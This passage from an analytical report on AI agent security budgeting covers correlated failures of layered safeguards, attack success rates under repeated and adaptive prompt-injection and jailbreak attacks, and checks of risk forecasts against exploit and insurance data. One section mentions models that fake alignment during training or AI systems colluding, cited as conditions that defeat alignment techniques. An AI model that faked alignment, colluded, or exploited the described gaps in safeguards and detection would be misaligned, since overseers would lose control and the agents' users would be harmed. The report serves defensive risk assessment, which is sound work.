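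Once the company has a judge and suitable rules, more judges are worth little. Yang's rules and all four judges together missed two of the 560 attacks, equivalent to a remaining loss of $14,000. Adding the other three judges would save about $36,000 a year but cost $750,000 at the price of the second judge.

All of these figures are for attacks written in advance. An attacker who learned the rules could write actions that match none of them, and the loss would return to $420,000, the same as with the single judge. Yang warns against treating two equivalent layers as protection from attackers who look for such gaps.

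### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, included an attacker who adapts. Their study, from August 2026, concerns attempts to make a chatbot answer 100 harmful requests. They tested seven safeguards, including a guard model that classifies requests and answers, a filter for unlikely text, and two probes that read the chatbot's internal activity. They argue that researchers have confused three quantities:

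- Shared vulnerability. The attacker writes a separate prompt for each safeguard, and the researcher checks whether the same harmful requests get past both.
- Shared failure on one prompt. Both safeguards see the same prompt, as the formula with r requires. Yang measured this quantity, without an adaptive attacker.
- Failure of the assembled stack. The attacker works against all the safeguards at once, as in a real deployment.

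Two safeguards can be vulnerable on the same requests even if no single prompt defeats both. Measuring the first quantity therefore doesn't give the second, and neither gives the third.

To test for shared vulnerability, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times against the chatbot with no safeguards. The runs succeeded on similar requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. The 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. The highest was only 0.026 above the figure for no safeguards, and estimates of that figure varied by 0.094. The safeguards weren't independent, but the experiment gave no reason to blame the way they were paired, even though correlations this high would normally look like strong evidence of a common weakness.

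Much of the correlation came from some requests being easier to get answered than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's argument. Accounting for this difficulty removed 71 percent of the average correlation, compared with 48 percent for a different attack and 34 percent for a different chatbot. In Yang's data, difficulty explained between 32 and 62 percent of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and scored escalations. Neither study could establish what caused the rest. The cause doesn't matter for the purchase decision, because an attack that fools both judges causes the same loss whatever the reason. It matters more to a developer trying to build a judge that fails differently.

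Correlations measured on shared prompts can also mislead. Two of the safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, and the chatbot gave its usual answer in both cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the undefended system in every such comparison. A very strong safeguard, on the other hand, misses too few prompts for a correlation to mean much.

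### One guard, two attacks

Only the guard model greatly reduced the first attack's success rate, from 74 to 3 percent. The guard had little effect on the second attack, which tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. That attack succeeded 22 percent of the time without any safeguard and 19 percent of the time with the guard. A company that had tested only the first attack would have concluded that the guard alone was nearly sufficient.

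The assembled stack also did worse than separate tests of its safeguards suggested. The table compares the measured results with two predictions. The first uses the product rule, or the matching formula for false alarms. The second counts the requests on which every safeguard failed when tested separately or, for false alarms, the harmless requests that at least one safeguard refused.

| | Product rule | Separate tests combined | Assembled stack |
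|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, six safeguards without the guard | about 14% | 47% | 57% |
| Harmless requests refused, all seven safeguards | 81% | 60% | 83% |

The best of the six safeguards let through 65 percent of attacks by itself, so adding the other five helped only slightly. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

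The false refusals show that layers can interact. Of 100 harmless requests, the stack refused 23 that no safeguard had refused separately. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the chatbot's instructions, so the combination produced refusals that neither caused alone. The independence formula came close to the measured 83 percent by coincidence, because overlap among the safeguards' separate refusals should have lowered the total to 60 percent, but their interactions raised it again.

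If two judges only read an action and vote on it, the company can measure their joint miss rate on a set of attacks by running both judges on that set. But if a layer rewrites what later layers see, the company has to test the whole stack, with harmless requests as well as attacks.

The percentages themselves shouldn't guide a purchase in late 2026. The two chatbots, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b, are small models from 2023, and Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna as the main one because its safety training is weak enough for attacks to succeed often. On Llama 2, repeated attacks on the undefended model gave results too inconsistent for the comparison of pairs to work. The full stack of six again let through more attacks than the combined tests predicted, 6.3 percent instead of 1.3 percent.

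### Shared failures among alignment techniques

The same question applies to the techniques developers use to make a model safe in the first place. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that pretends to be aligned during training. They judged that three techniques that fit easily into current training have almost the same weaknesses: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. The last two are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and learning from human feedback is vulnerable to five of those six. The sixth is collusion between AI systems, which can't affect feedback that comes only from people.

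Some other combinations looked better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, and Dung and Mai think it could still work under several conditions that would make debate fail. But six of the seven techniques, including these two, depend on the model's training carrying over safely to new situations. If it doesn't, the six could all fail together, and no combination of them would remove that risk.

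The comparison is based on analysis rather than measurement, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory and highly uncertain. They don't estimate how likely any of the conditions are. Two techniques listed with the same weakness may also fail at different times or to different degrees, so the comparison can't provide a value for r or γ, but it can help a developer decide which combinations to test first.

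## Do measured miss rates hold against repeated and adaptive attacks?

In the running example, a judge failed to stop 10.5 percent of the harmful actions on a fixed list. This miss rate differs from the chance of a breach over a year because attackers can try many times, some targets are much harder to break than others, and attackers learn. A formula can account for repeated attempts and unequal difficulty. Learning is harder to predict, and it changed the results most in recent tests.

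### Many attempts on unequal targets

A target here is one task or deployment that an attacker tries to hijack, such as an agent summarising an inbox. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. As in Lohn's blockade model, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 10 percent, ten attempts break 65 percent of targets under the pooled formula, which applies one average rate to every target.

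Now suppose half of the targets are immune and the other half fail 20 percent of the time. The average rate is still 10 percent, but ten attempts break only

0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45 percent

of targets. A hundred attempts break 50 percent, while the pooled formula gives more than 99.9 percent. For a given average rate, unequal difficulty can only lower the share of targets that attackers break. The reason is that (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that a target survives k attempts, is convex in p, so the hard targets add more survivors than the easy ones take away.

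However, unequal difficulty doesn't reduce the average number of successful attempts. If half of the example agent's tasks are immune and attacks on the other half succeed 21 percent of the time, 200 attempts spread evenly still succeed 21 times on average. An attacker who finds the vulnerable half and targets only those tasks will average 42 successes, doubling the company's yearly loss to $840,000.

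### The beta-binomial model

Real targets rarely divide neatly into two groups. The beta-binomial model gives each target its own success rate and assumes that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β), and the chance that k attempts on a random target all fail is

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

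Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. The factors rise towards 1 because a target that has survived many attempts is probably hard to attack.

The table compares three sets of targets with the same average rate. The beta-binomial column uses α = 0.5 and β = 4.5.

| Attempts per target | All targets equal | Half immune | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
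| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 45% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 93% |

A company that knew only the success rates after one and ten attempts couldn't distinguish the last two columns, even though their rates differ by 30 percentage points after 100 attempts.

To fit the model, a tester must attack each of many targets several times and record the number of successes for each. One attempt per target is enough to estimate the average success rate, but not how much the rate varies between targets. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 159 harmful requests to two chatbots, using three automated attacks and two ways of scoring the answers. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average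 error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12 points. It assumed that each request would keep succeeding at exactly its observed rate, and so treated every request with no successes in 100 attempts as permanently safe.

For a large number of attempts k, the share of targets that have withstood every attempt falls roughly in proportion to k^(−α), so risk grows slowly when α is small. One remark in the paper states this relationship in reverse, although the paper's formulas are correct. Differences in growth rate can change which attack is more dangerous as attempts accumulate. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but overtook it within 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93 percent of requests, compared with 75 percent for the other.

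Feng and colleagues assume that every attempt is an independent draw from the same attack, so the attacker in their model never learns from earlier attempts. They also warn that the fitted parameters are specific to one combination of requests, attack, model and scoring method. A company therefore can't use their α and β for its own agent.

### What the published curves show

Some developers now publish attack success rates by number of attempts in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's are the most detailed. In March 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat found no such breakdown in the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. Many of the comparable figures for other developers' models come from Anthropic's cards, which include results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the British and American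 government AI institutes and several developers, using attacks submitted to public competitions.

The table compares measured results for prompt injection attacks with the pooled formula. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figure comes from VentureBeat. The GPT-5.6 Sol figure comes from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, and the rest come from Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1. Probes are an extra safeguard that inspects what the agent's tools return.

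| Model and safeguards | Attack | Success per attempt | Attempts | Pooled formula | Targets broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, safeguards not specified | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 34% |
| Opus 4.5, safeguards not specified | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Opus 5, standard classifiers only | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
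| Fable 5.1, standard classifiers only | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Opus 4.6, no safeguards | Computer use | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 79% |
| Opus 5, no probes | Trained attacker, coding | 2.7% | 200 | 99.6% | 68% |
| Opus 5, with probes | Trained attacker, coding | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 28% |
| Opus 5, no probes | Trained attacker, computer use | 0.18% | 200 | 30% | 7% |

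The pooled formula works for Fable 5.1 because only five of 7,124 attack runs succeeded, so hardly any target failed twice. Elsewhere it overestimates, often badly. In the last row, all five successful attempts were on a single scenario out of 14.

The Opus 4.5 results look much like the example with immune targets. If 37 percent of the targets were immune and each attempt on the rest succeeded 7.5 percent of the time, the success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts would be 4.7, 34 and 63 percent, almost exactly as measured. A beta-binomial curve that matches the first two results predicts about 85 percent after 100 attempts. Three data points can't establish which model is right, but they are a reason to test with many attempts instead of relying on a curve fitted to results from the first ten.

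Comparisons between companies need more caution because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their safeguards against prompt injection, while the public versions of other models may include some. On the September benchmark, the best model from a company other than Anthropic was Gemini 3.7 Flash. Attackers broke it 9.2 percent of the time within 15 attempts, and most of the others between 24 and 53 percent of the time. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test.

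Attack success rates also vary by setting. In July, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 without extra safeguards succeeded on 0.45 percent of attempts in coding and 29.7 percent in web browsing, though the two tests used different attackers.

### When the attacker improves

Each curve so far describes a particular attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed that a defence's results against old attacks can be a poor guide to its results against new ones. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded 71 percent of the time against the detector PIGuard, one of the 12, compared with 2 percent in Li and colleagues' tests.

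The automated search broke 69 percent of a selected set of scenarios, while human participants in a competition together broke all of them.

These results don't provide a miss rate for a given attacker budget either, and a company needs to know both how often attacks succeed and how much effort they take. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

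Anthropic's September card comes closer to isolating the effect of a better attacker. Gray Swan ran two versions of its automated attacker, Shade, on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan had trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. The results are for models that reason before answering.

| Model and safeguards | Success per attempt, older attacker | Success per attempt, newer attacker | Scenarios broken, older | Scenarios broken, newer |
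|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, no probes | 2.7% | 90.9% | 27 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, with probes | 0.39% | 18.2% | 11 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, no probes | 9.3% | 56.9% | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, with probes | 2.1% | 12.8% | 18 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, no probes | 0.3% | 19.5% | 7 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

With probes on, the older attacker had not broken Opus 5 in 29 of the 40 scenarios after 200 attempts. The newer attacker broke it in all 29. No curve fitted to the older attacker's results could have predicted this, because the scenarios it never broke gave no information about an attack that didn't yet exist. Without probes, Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much worse against the newer one.

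Part of the difference between models comes from which model answered. When a classifier for dangerous topics blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. All of the newer attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Buyers are exposed to the combined system, so its rate is the relevant one for them, but that rate could change a lot if Anthropic adjusted the classifier.

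With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 web-browsing scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the same attacks might still succeed in as many as 2.7 percent of real scenarios. The attackers had also developed their attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, rather than against these safeguards. The result is therefore good evidence that the safeguards stop existing attacks, but weak evidence that they would stop an attacker who studied them first.

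### What a budget model should use

The attacker used in testing can change whether a defense is worth buying. If the running example's 200 attempts a year succeeded at the rate measured for Opus 5 with probes against the older attacker, the expected loss would be about $16,000. At the newer attacker's rate, it would be $728,000. A second judge that costs $250,000 and catches half of the successful attacks would save $8,000 in the first case and $364,000 in the second.

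Instead of a single miss rate, the model should therefore use a success curve, written S(k), which gives the chance that an attacker breaks a target with effort k. Effort can be a number of attempts, hours of work or dollars of computing. Each type of attacker needs its own curve, and the expected loss is the sum over types of

number of attackers × S(k) × cost of a breach.

Suppose 150 attackers each make one attempt in a year, with a 10.5 percent chance of success and a cost to the company of $20,000 per breach. Another five study the company first, succeed 90 percent of the time and cost it $200,000 per breach. The expected yearly loss is $315,000 from the large group and $900,000 from the five specialists. The success rate across all attackers would be 13 percent, which describes neither group. The attackers' effort may also depend on the defences, as in the Stackelberg models.

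A success curve should also be reported with its date. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of breaking Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0 percent in the July card and 4.8 percent in September. By then Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the test also included answers from the substitute model. Both figures are correct, but a company still using the July figure would underestimate the September rate by more than half.

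A company should retest whenever it changes the model, the safeguards or the agent's tools, and whenever a much stronger attacker becomes available for testing. It should also set a maximum age for results. Three months seems reasonable given how much the figures changed between July and September. Each retest should repeat the old attacks, because a change in those results means that the system has changed, and add new ones to check whether attackers can now get past it.

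The company can judge how urgent a retest is by comparing its current estimate of the miss rate with the rate that would change its decision. In the running example, a second judge that catches half of the first judge's misses pays for itself once the first judge's miss rate exceeds 12.5 percent. The current estimate is 10.5 percent, so even a small improvement by attackers could change the decision. If the estimate were 1 percent, attackers would have to become more than twelve times as successful to change it.

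### Can real attackers make that many attempts?

Anthropic calls its adaptive tests "deliberately permissive". Real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment they target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Rate limits and account bans can also restrict the number of attempts. On the Opus 4.5 curve, limiting an attacker to 10 attempts instead of 100 would cut the chance of success from 63 to 34 percent.

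How much detection helps depends on the quality of the attack. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance d of getting the attacker caught and permanently blocked. The chance of succeeding first is

p / (p + d(1 − p)),

which is the one-layer case of the exact formula for Lohn's learning attacker. If d is 5 percent, an attacker who succeeds on 0.39 percent of attempts gets in only 7 percent of the time. One who succeeds on 18.2 percent gets in 82 percent of the time, because there are so few failures to notice. Detection is therefore strong protection against clumsy attackers and weak protection against those who have already perfected their attack.

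Attackers who buy access to the same model can practise on a private copy of a similar agent, where the target company can't see or ban them. Practice on one model can also carry over to another. Gray Swan trained the older Shade attacker on earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the newer ones. However, both Shade attackers had trained on the test scenarios, so their results don't show how well they would do against an unfamiliar company's agent. This supports Anthropic's point about hidden deployment details, unless those details leak or the company uses a standard product that anyone can buy.

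Limits on attempts work best when attackers need their own accounts, as when they try to make a chatbot answer harmful requests. In a prompt injection attack, the account usually belongs to the victim. Banning it would stop the victim's work but not the attacker, who can send the next malicious email from a new address.

An attacker can also make one attempt on each of many targets. Anthropic notes that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 1 percent, which Anthropic has called a meaningful risk, a thousand emails would compromise about ten agents, and no single customer would see a second attempt. A provider that monitors all its customers can block the attack everywhere as soon as one failed email reveals it. If each failed email has a 5 percent chance of doing so and blocking is immediate, an attacker who sends the emails one at a time compromises only about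 0.2 agents on average. If all thousand arrive before the provider can respond, the average is still ten.

The company should therefore include detection in its success curve only to the extent that it has measured detection. It could hire testers who don't know the deployment in advance, let them practise on their own accounts, and record how many attempts they make on the live system before someone notices and blocks them. It could then use those results in place of the assumed limit on k.

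## How security models are checked against breaches, exploits and insurance claims

Tests with hired attackers show how a system performs against those attackers. Checking a budget model's forecasts requires comparing them with what later happened. AI agents have a short history of real losses, but researchers have tested similar models against ordinary cybersecurity's large records of exploits, breaches and insurance claims.

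### Scoring a probability forecast

A single outcome can't show that a 10 percent forecast was wrong, so a test needs many forecasts. They should be calibrated, meaning that about 10 percent of the events with a 10 percent forecast happen. They should also discriminate, meaning that events that happen have higher forecasts than events that don't. The Brier score reflects both, and a lower score is better. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

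Suppose a provider runs 1,000 agents for its customers and forecasts which will have a security incident next month. It gives 800 agents a 1 percent chance and 200 agents with broad permissions a 10 percent chance. Eight of the 800 and 20 of the 200 then have incidents, so the calibration is perfect. The Brier score is

(8 × 0.99² + 792 × 0.01² + 20 × 0.9² + 180 × 0.1²) / 1,000 = 0.0259.

The table compares this forecast with three others. The ranking score, usually called ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen agent with an incident had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen agent without one, counting ties as half.

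| Forecast | Incidents predicted | Ranking score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 28 | 0.76 | 0.0259 |
| 2% and 20% | 56 | 0.76 | 0.0280 |
| 2.8% for every agent | 28 | 0.50 | 0.0272 |
| 0% for every agent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0280 |

Doubling the forecasts doesn't change the ranking, so the provider could still use the doubled forecasts to decide which agents to inspect first. But a budget based on them would assume twice the true loss, and they have a worse Brier score than the base rate, which gives every agent the same 2.8 percent. The table also shows that a Brier score near zero means little when incidents are rare, since even the best forecast here improves on the base rate by only 5 percent.

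A model should be tested on data from a later period than the data used to build it. If a researcher splits the records at random, records from the same attack campaign can end up in both the training and test sets, which can make the model look better at predicting new attacks than it is.

### Forecasting which software flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a good case to study because the events it predicts happen often. Each day, it estimates the chance that someone will observe an attempt to exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days, for every flaw in the public CVE catalogue. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports observed attempts against about 12,000 flaws a month.

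*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports a Brier score (mean squared error) of 0.0162 for version 3 of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which was trained on data up to October 2022 and tested on that December. Attackers tried to exploit nearly 8,000 of about 190,000 published flaws that month, so a forecast that gave every flaw the same 4 percent chance would have scored about 0.040. Version 3's error was about 60 percent lower, and its forecasts closely matched the observed frequencies.

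Its accuracy fell slightly over the next two years, which was one reason for version 4. Version 5 has been in use since June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 for version 5 and 0.514 for version 4 on the same data from May. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025. These are the developer's own figures for a single date. The announcement reports improved calibration but gives no number for it.

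Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested version 4 independently. They assumed that a security team could examine 5 percent of new flaws, and compared choosing them by EPSS with choosing them by CVSS, the standard severity score, 30 days after each flaw's publication. They then counted how many of the chosen flaws the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities within the next 180 days.

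| Flaws published | Later in CISA's catalogue | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |

EPSS did better than CVSS in 2025 regardless of how ties were broken. So many flaws share a CVSS score of 9.8 that a tie-breaking rule filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list, but even the best possible tie-breaking would have caught only nine of the flaws that CISA later listed. The 2026 result doesn't favour either system, because a different tie-breaking rule could have reversed it. More than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were on neither the EPSS list nor the CVSS list. Nobody could have repeated the full test on version 5 by early December 2026, because 180 days had not passed since its release.

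EPSS is less useful for estimating one company's losses. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, explains that the score covers exploitation attempts against any organisation's systems. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that fewer than 5 percent of exploited flaws reach more than 10 percent of organisations. Suppose a flaw has a score of 50 percent and, if attackers use it, they try it on 4 percent of companies. A typical company with the flaw then has a 2 percent chance of seeing an attempt. If its defences stop nine attempts in ten, the chance of a successful one is about 0.2 percent. EPSS can't provide that last estimate because, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out, it doesn't account for a company's own controls or the damage.

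Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, add that EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited, because the model excludes past exploitation by design. Its training data come from a few monitoring companies, and no public dataset exists for checking its probabilities thoroughly. EPSS also covers only flaws in the CVE catalogue, which usually has no entry for an instruction that someone hides in an email to an AI agent.

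### What claims and incident records show

Insurance claims record losses, not attempted attacks. The insurer Coalition has more than 100,000 policyholders, and Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that its claim rate in 2025 was 1.54 percent and its average claim was $116,000. That is one claim per policyholder every 65 years, or about $1,800 in claims per policyholder each year. A company whose model predicts 21 successful attacks a year, as in the running example, should be able to explain why its prediction is so far above this average. One possible reason is that $20,000 losses often don't become claims, because the policyholder pays the first part of any loss.

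Insurers' figures depend on whom they insure, so a builder who uses one insurer's claim rate also assumes that insurer's mix of customers. Coalition's average claim fell by 19 percent in 2025, which the company credited to better security and faster response. Yet At-Bay's *The 2026 InsurSec Report* (2026), based on more than 100,000 policy years, describes the frequency and size of claims in 2025 as the highest ever. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) finds that small firms in Europe and Britain claim about as often as those in the United States, while medium-sized and large firms claim much less often.

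Insurance claims help show what makes a breach expensive. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) puts the average ransomware claim at $302,000 when attackers stole data as well as encrypting it, twice the average for encryption alone. This gives builders of AI agents a reason to estimate the cost of data theft separately from the cost of disruption.

There is less evidence on controls. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, matched clients' answers about 12 security controls to their claims. Recamara reports in *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* that firms that rehearsed their response to an incident were 13 percent less likely to have a material one. Response planning ranked fourth among the 12 controls, below software that detects and responds to attacks on individual machines.

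*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares payouts by the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups. The quarter of these groups with the lowest ratio of payouts to premiums had a ratio 29 percent below the market's, on average over eight years. The paper credits careful customer selection, required security controls and security advice, and argues that accurate pricing can't explain the whole gap. But because these insurers were selected for their low ratios, luck alone would produce some gap. The comparison also can't separate the effect of better controls from that of choosing safer customers.

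Public incident records are large but uneven. Guo, Zhang and Quan (2025), in *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors*, describe three databases with more than 9,000, 10,000 and 14,000 incidents. Only about 3,000 records in the second database have a medium or high confidence rating. When Guo and colleagues combined several sources with more than 500 facts about each company, they could predict with reasonable accuracy which types of incident a company would have, but struggled to predict how many.

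### Why a useless control can look effective

Customer reviews were among the facts that improved Guo and colleagues' breach predictions. Better reviews don't themselves prevent breaches, but they probably reflect how well a company is run. Security controls may also partly reflect how well a company is run.

Suppose 1,000 well-run firms each have a 1 percent chance of a breach in a year, and 1,000 badly run firms each have a 3 percent chance. A vendor sells a control that does nothing, and well-run firms are more likely to buy it.

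| | Well-run firms | Badly run firms | Share with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the control | 800 | 200 | 1.4% |
| Without the control | 200 | 800 | 2.6% |

The control appears to cut breaches by 46 percent. Much smaller differences between firms could easily hide a real effect of 13 percent, or make one appear where none exists.

Firms that buy controls after an attack create the opposite error. In a group of 10,000 firms, each has a 2 percent chance of a breach in a year, and a control halves that chance. If 1,000 firms have the control in January, 10 of them suffer a breach that year, as do 180 of the other 9,000. Half of those 180 then buy the control. A survey in December finds that 9.2 percent of the firms with the control had a breach that year, compared with 1.0 percent of the firms without it. To avoid this error, a study has to record which controls each firm had before the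 period it measures.

Unrecorded breaches also distort the comparison. Guo and colleagues cite an IBM survey in which companies took more than 200 days on average to detect a data breach, and companies have little reason to publicise the ones they find. Recorded breaches in the United States rose substantially after states began to require notification. If a monitoring system prevents 30 percent of breaches but raises the share that a firm detects from 50 to 90 percent, the firm records 63 breaches instead of 50 for every 100 that would have happened without the system. Recorded breaches therefore rise by 26 percent even though fewer breaches occur.

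Daniel Woods, a researcher at Coalition, has studied how much researchers can learn about security controls from insurance claims. Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, a summary of an interview with Woods, contrasts security with medicine, where researchers can run controlled trials. A trial of ordinary security controls would need about 56,000 firms in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 13 percent reduction from Coalition's claim rate.

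An AI provider could switch on a second judge for a random half of its customers and compare incident rates between the two groups. Random assignment would keep differences between firms from biasing the comparison. If 2 percent of customers would otherwise have an incident each year and the judge halved that, about 2,300 customers in each group would be enough to detect the effect. The provider would still need to find incidents equally well in both groups.

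### A weekly forecast for 110,000 machines

*A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (Peters and Eian, September 2026) tested a model on later data. The model was meant to replace guesses about how often losses occur, one of the inputs to FAIR, with forecasts from security monitoring. The data came from 110,924 machines at 23 organisations that use the Norwegian security firm Mnemonic. Each week, the model used a machine's exposure, known flaws, security controls and recent threats to forecast whether the machine would appear in a security incident the following week.

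The data covered 12 weeks. Peters and Eian used the earliest weeks to choose and tune a model, then repeatedly trained it on all the weeks so far and tested it on the next week.

| Measure | Average result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score (ROC-AUC) | 0.90 | 0.50 for a random ranking |
| Precision-recall score | 0.23 | About 0.001 for a random ranking |
| Accuracy | 99.87% | 99.87% for always forecasting "no incident" |
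| Calibration error | 0.094 percentage points | Incidents affect 0.134% of machines a week |

The model ranks machines well enough that a security team able to inspect only a few hundred a week would find far more incidents with it than by choosing at random. Its accuracy isn't evidence of skill, because a forecast that never predicts an incident is equally accurate. Peters and Eian call the calibration good, but the average error is about 70 percent of the incident rate. Performance dropped sharply in one of the test weeks, possibly because attackers or the organisations had changed their behaviour.

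The most useful predictor was whether the machine had been in an incident the week before. Some of the model's success may therefore come from recognising ongoing incidents, which is less valuable than predicting new ones. The test also used the same 23 organisations throughout, so it doesn't show how well the model would work at a new customer.

The weekly number of machines with incidents was much harder to predict than incidents on individual machines. Its variance was about 37 times what it would be if machines had incidents independently. Suppose a company has 100,000 machines and expects 100 to have incidents next week. If the machines were independent, the count would nearly always be between 80 and 120. With the observed variance, the standard deviation is about 61, so a count of 200 would not be very surprising. As with layers, accurate probabilities for individual machines don't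 give an accurate joint probability.

### Updating a control's effectiveness from local data

Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, a paper from July, try to turn global EPSS scores into a forecast for one organisation. To do so they need the share of attacks that each control prevents, which is one minus its miss rate. They describe it with a beta distribution, the flexible curve from the previous section, and update it by counting:

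Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + attacks prevented, β + attacks missed).

Suppose experts think a judge stops 80 percent of attacks, and the company gives their opinion the weight of ten observations. The company's estimate then starts as a Beta(8, 2) distribution. If the judge stops 30 of 50 simulated attacks, the distribution becomes Beta(38, 22), with an average of 38/60, or 63 percent. After another 500 attacks, the experts' opinion would have little effect on the estimate.

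The source of the counts matters more than the formula. As Shaffer and Voicu point out, a control's own logs leave out the attacks it failed to detect. If the judge stops 700 of 1,000 attacks and nobody notices the other 300, the logs contain 700 successes and no failures. Adding these counts to the experts' estimate of Beta(8, 2) gives Beta(708, 2), which implies a miss rate of 0.3 percent when the true rate is 30 percent. Shaffer and Voicu hope that the experts' estimate will keep the estimated success rate down, but it is worth only ten observations against 700 log entries. Their other remedy, updating from penetration tests and simulated attacks, is much better because the tester knows how many attempts there were.

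The rest of the model makes two assumptions that an AI builder shouldn't copy. It multiplies the miss rates of controls that cover the same kind of attack, which assumes that they fail independently, though Yang's pairs of judges did not. It also applies the global EPSS score to every copy of a flaw. In the paper's synthetic example, with about 3,000 machines, five repairs remove 29 expected exploits a day, or more than 10,000 a year. No ordinary organisation of that size has that many exploits, so the totals are useful at most for ranking repairs.

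Shaffer and Voicu did not test their forecasts out of sample. They used 1,362 entries in CISA's catalogue to fit one part of their model, the rate at which a flaw becomes less likely to be exploited as it ages. In their simulation, the ranking of repairs changes little when the estimates of control effectiveness vary, but this stability is not evidence that the ranking is accurate. Peters and Eian therefore have the stronger evidence, although their model doesn't estimate the miss rate of any control.

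### Heavy-tailed losses

Even a perfect forecast of how many breaches will happen can leave a company badly wrong about what they will cost. Losses are heavy-tailed when a few extreme ones make up much of the total. A common model is the power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m/x)ᵃ,

where m is the smallest possible loss and a controls how quickly large losses become rare. The average loss is am/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

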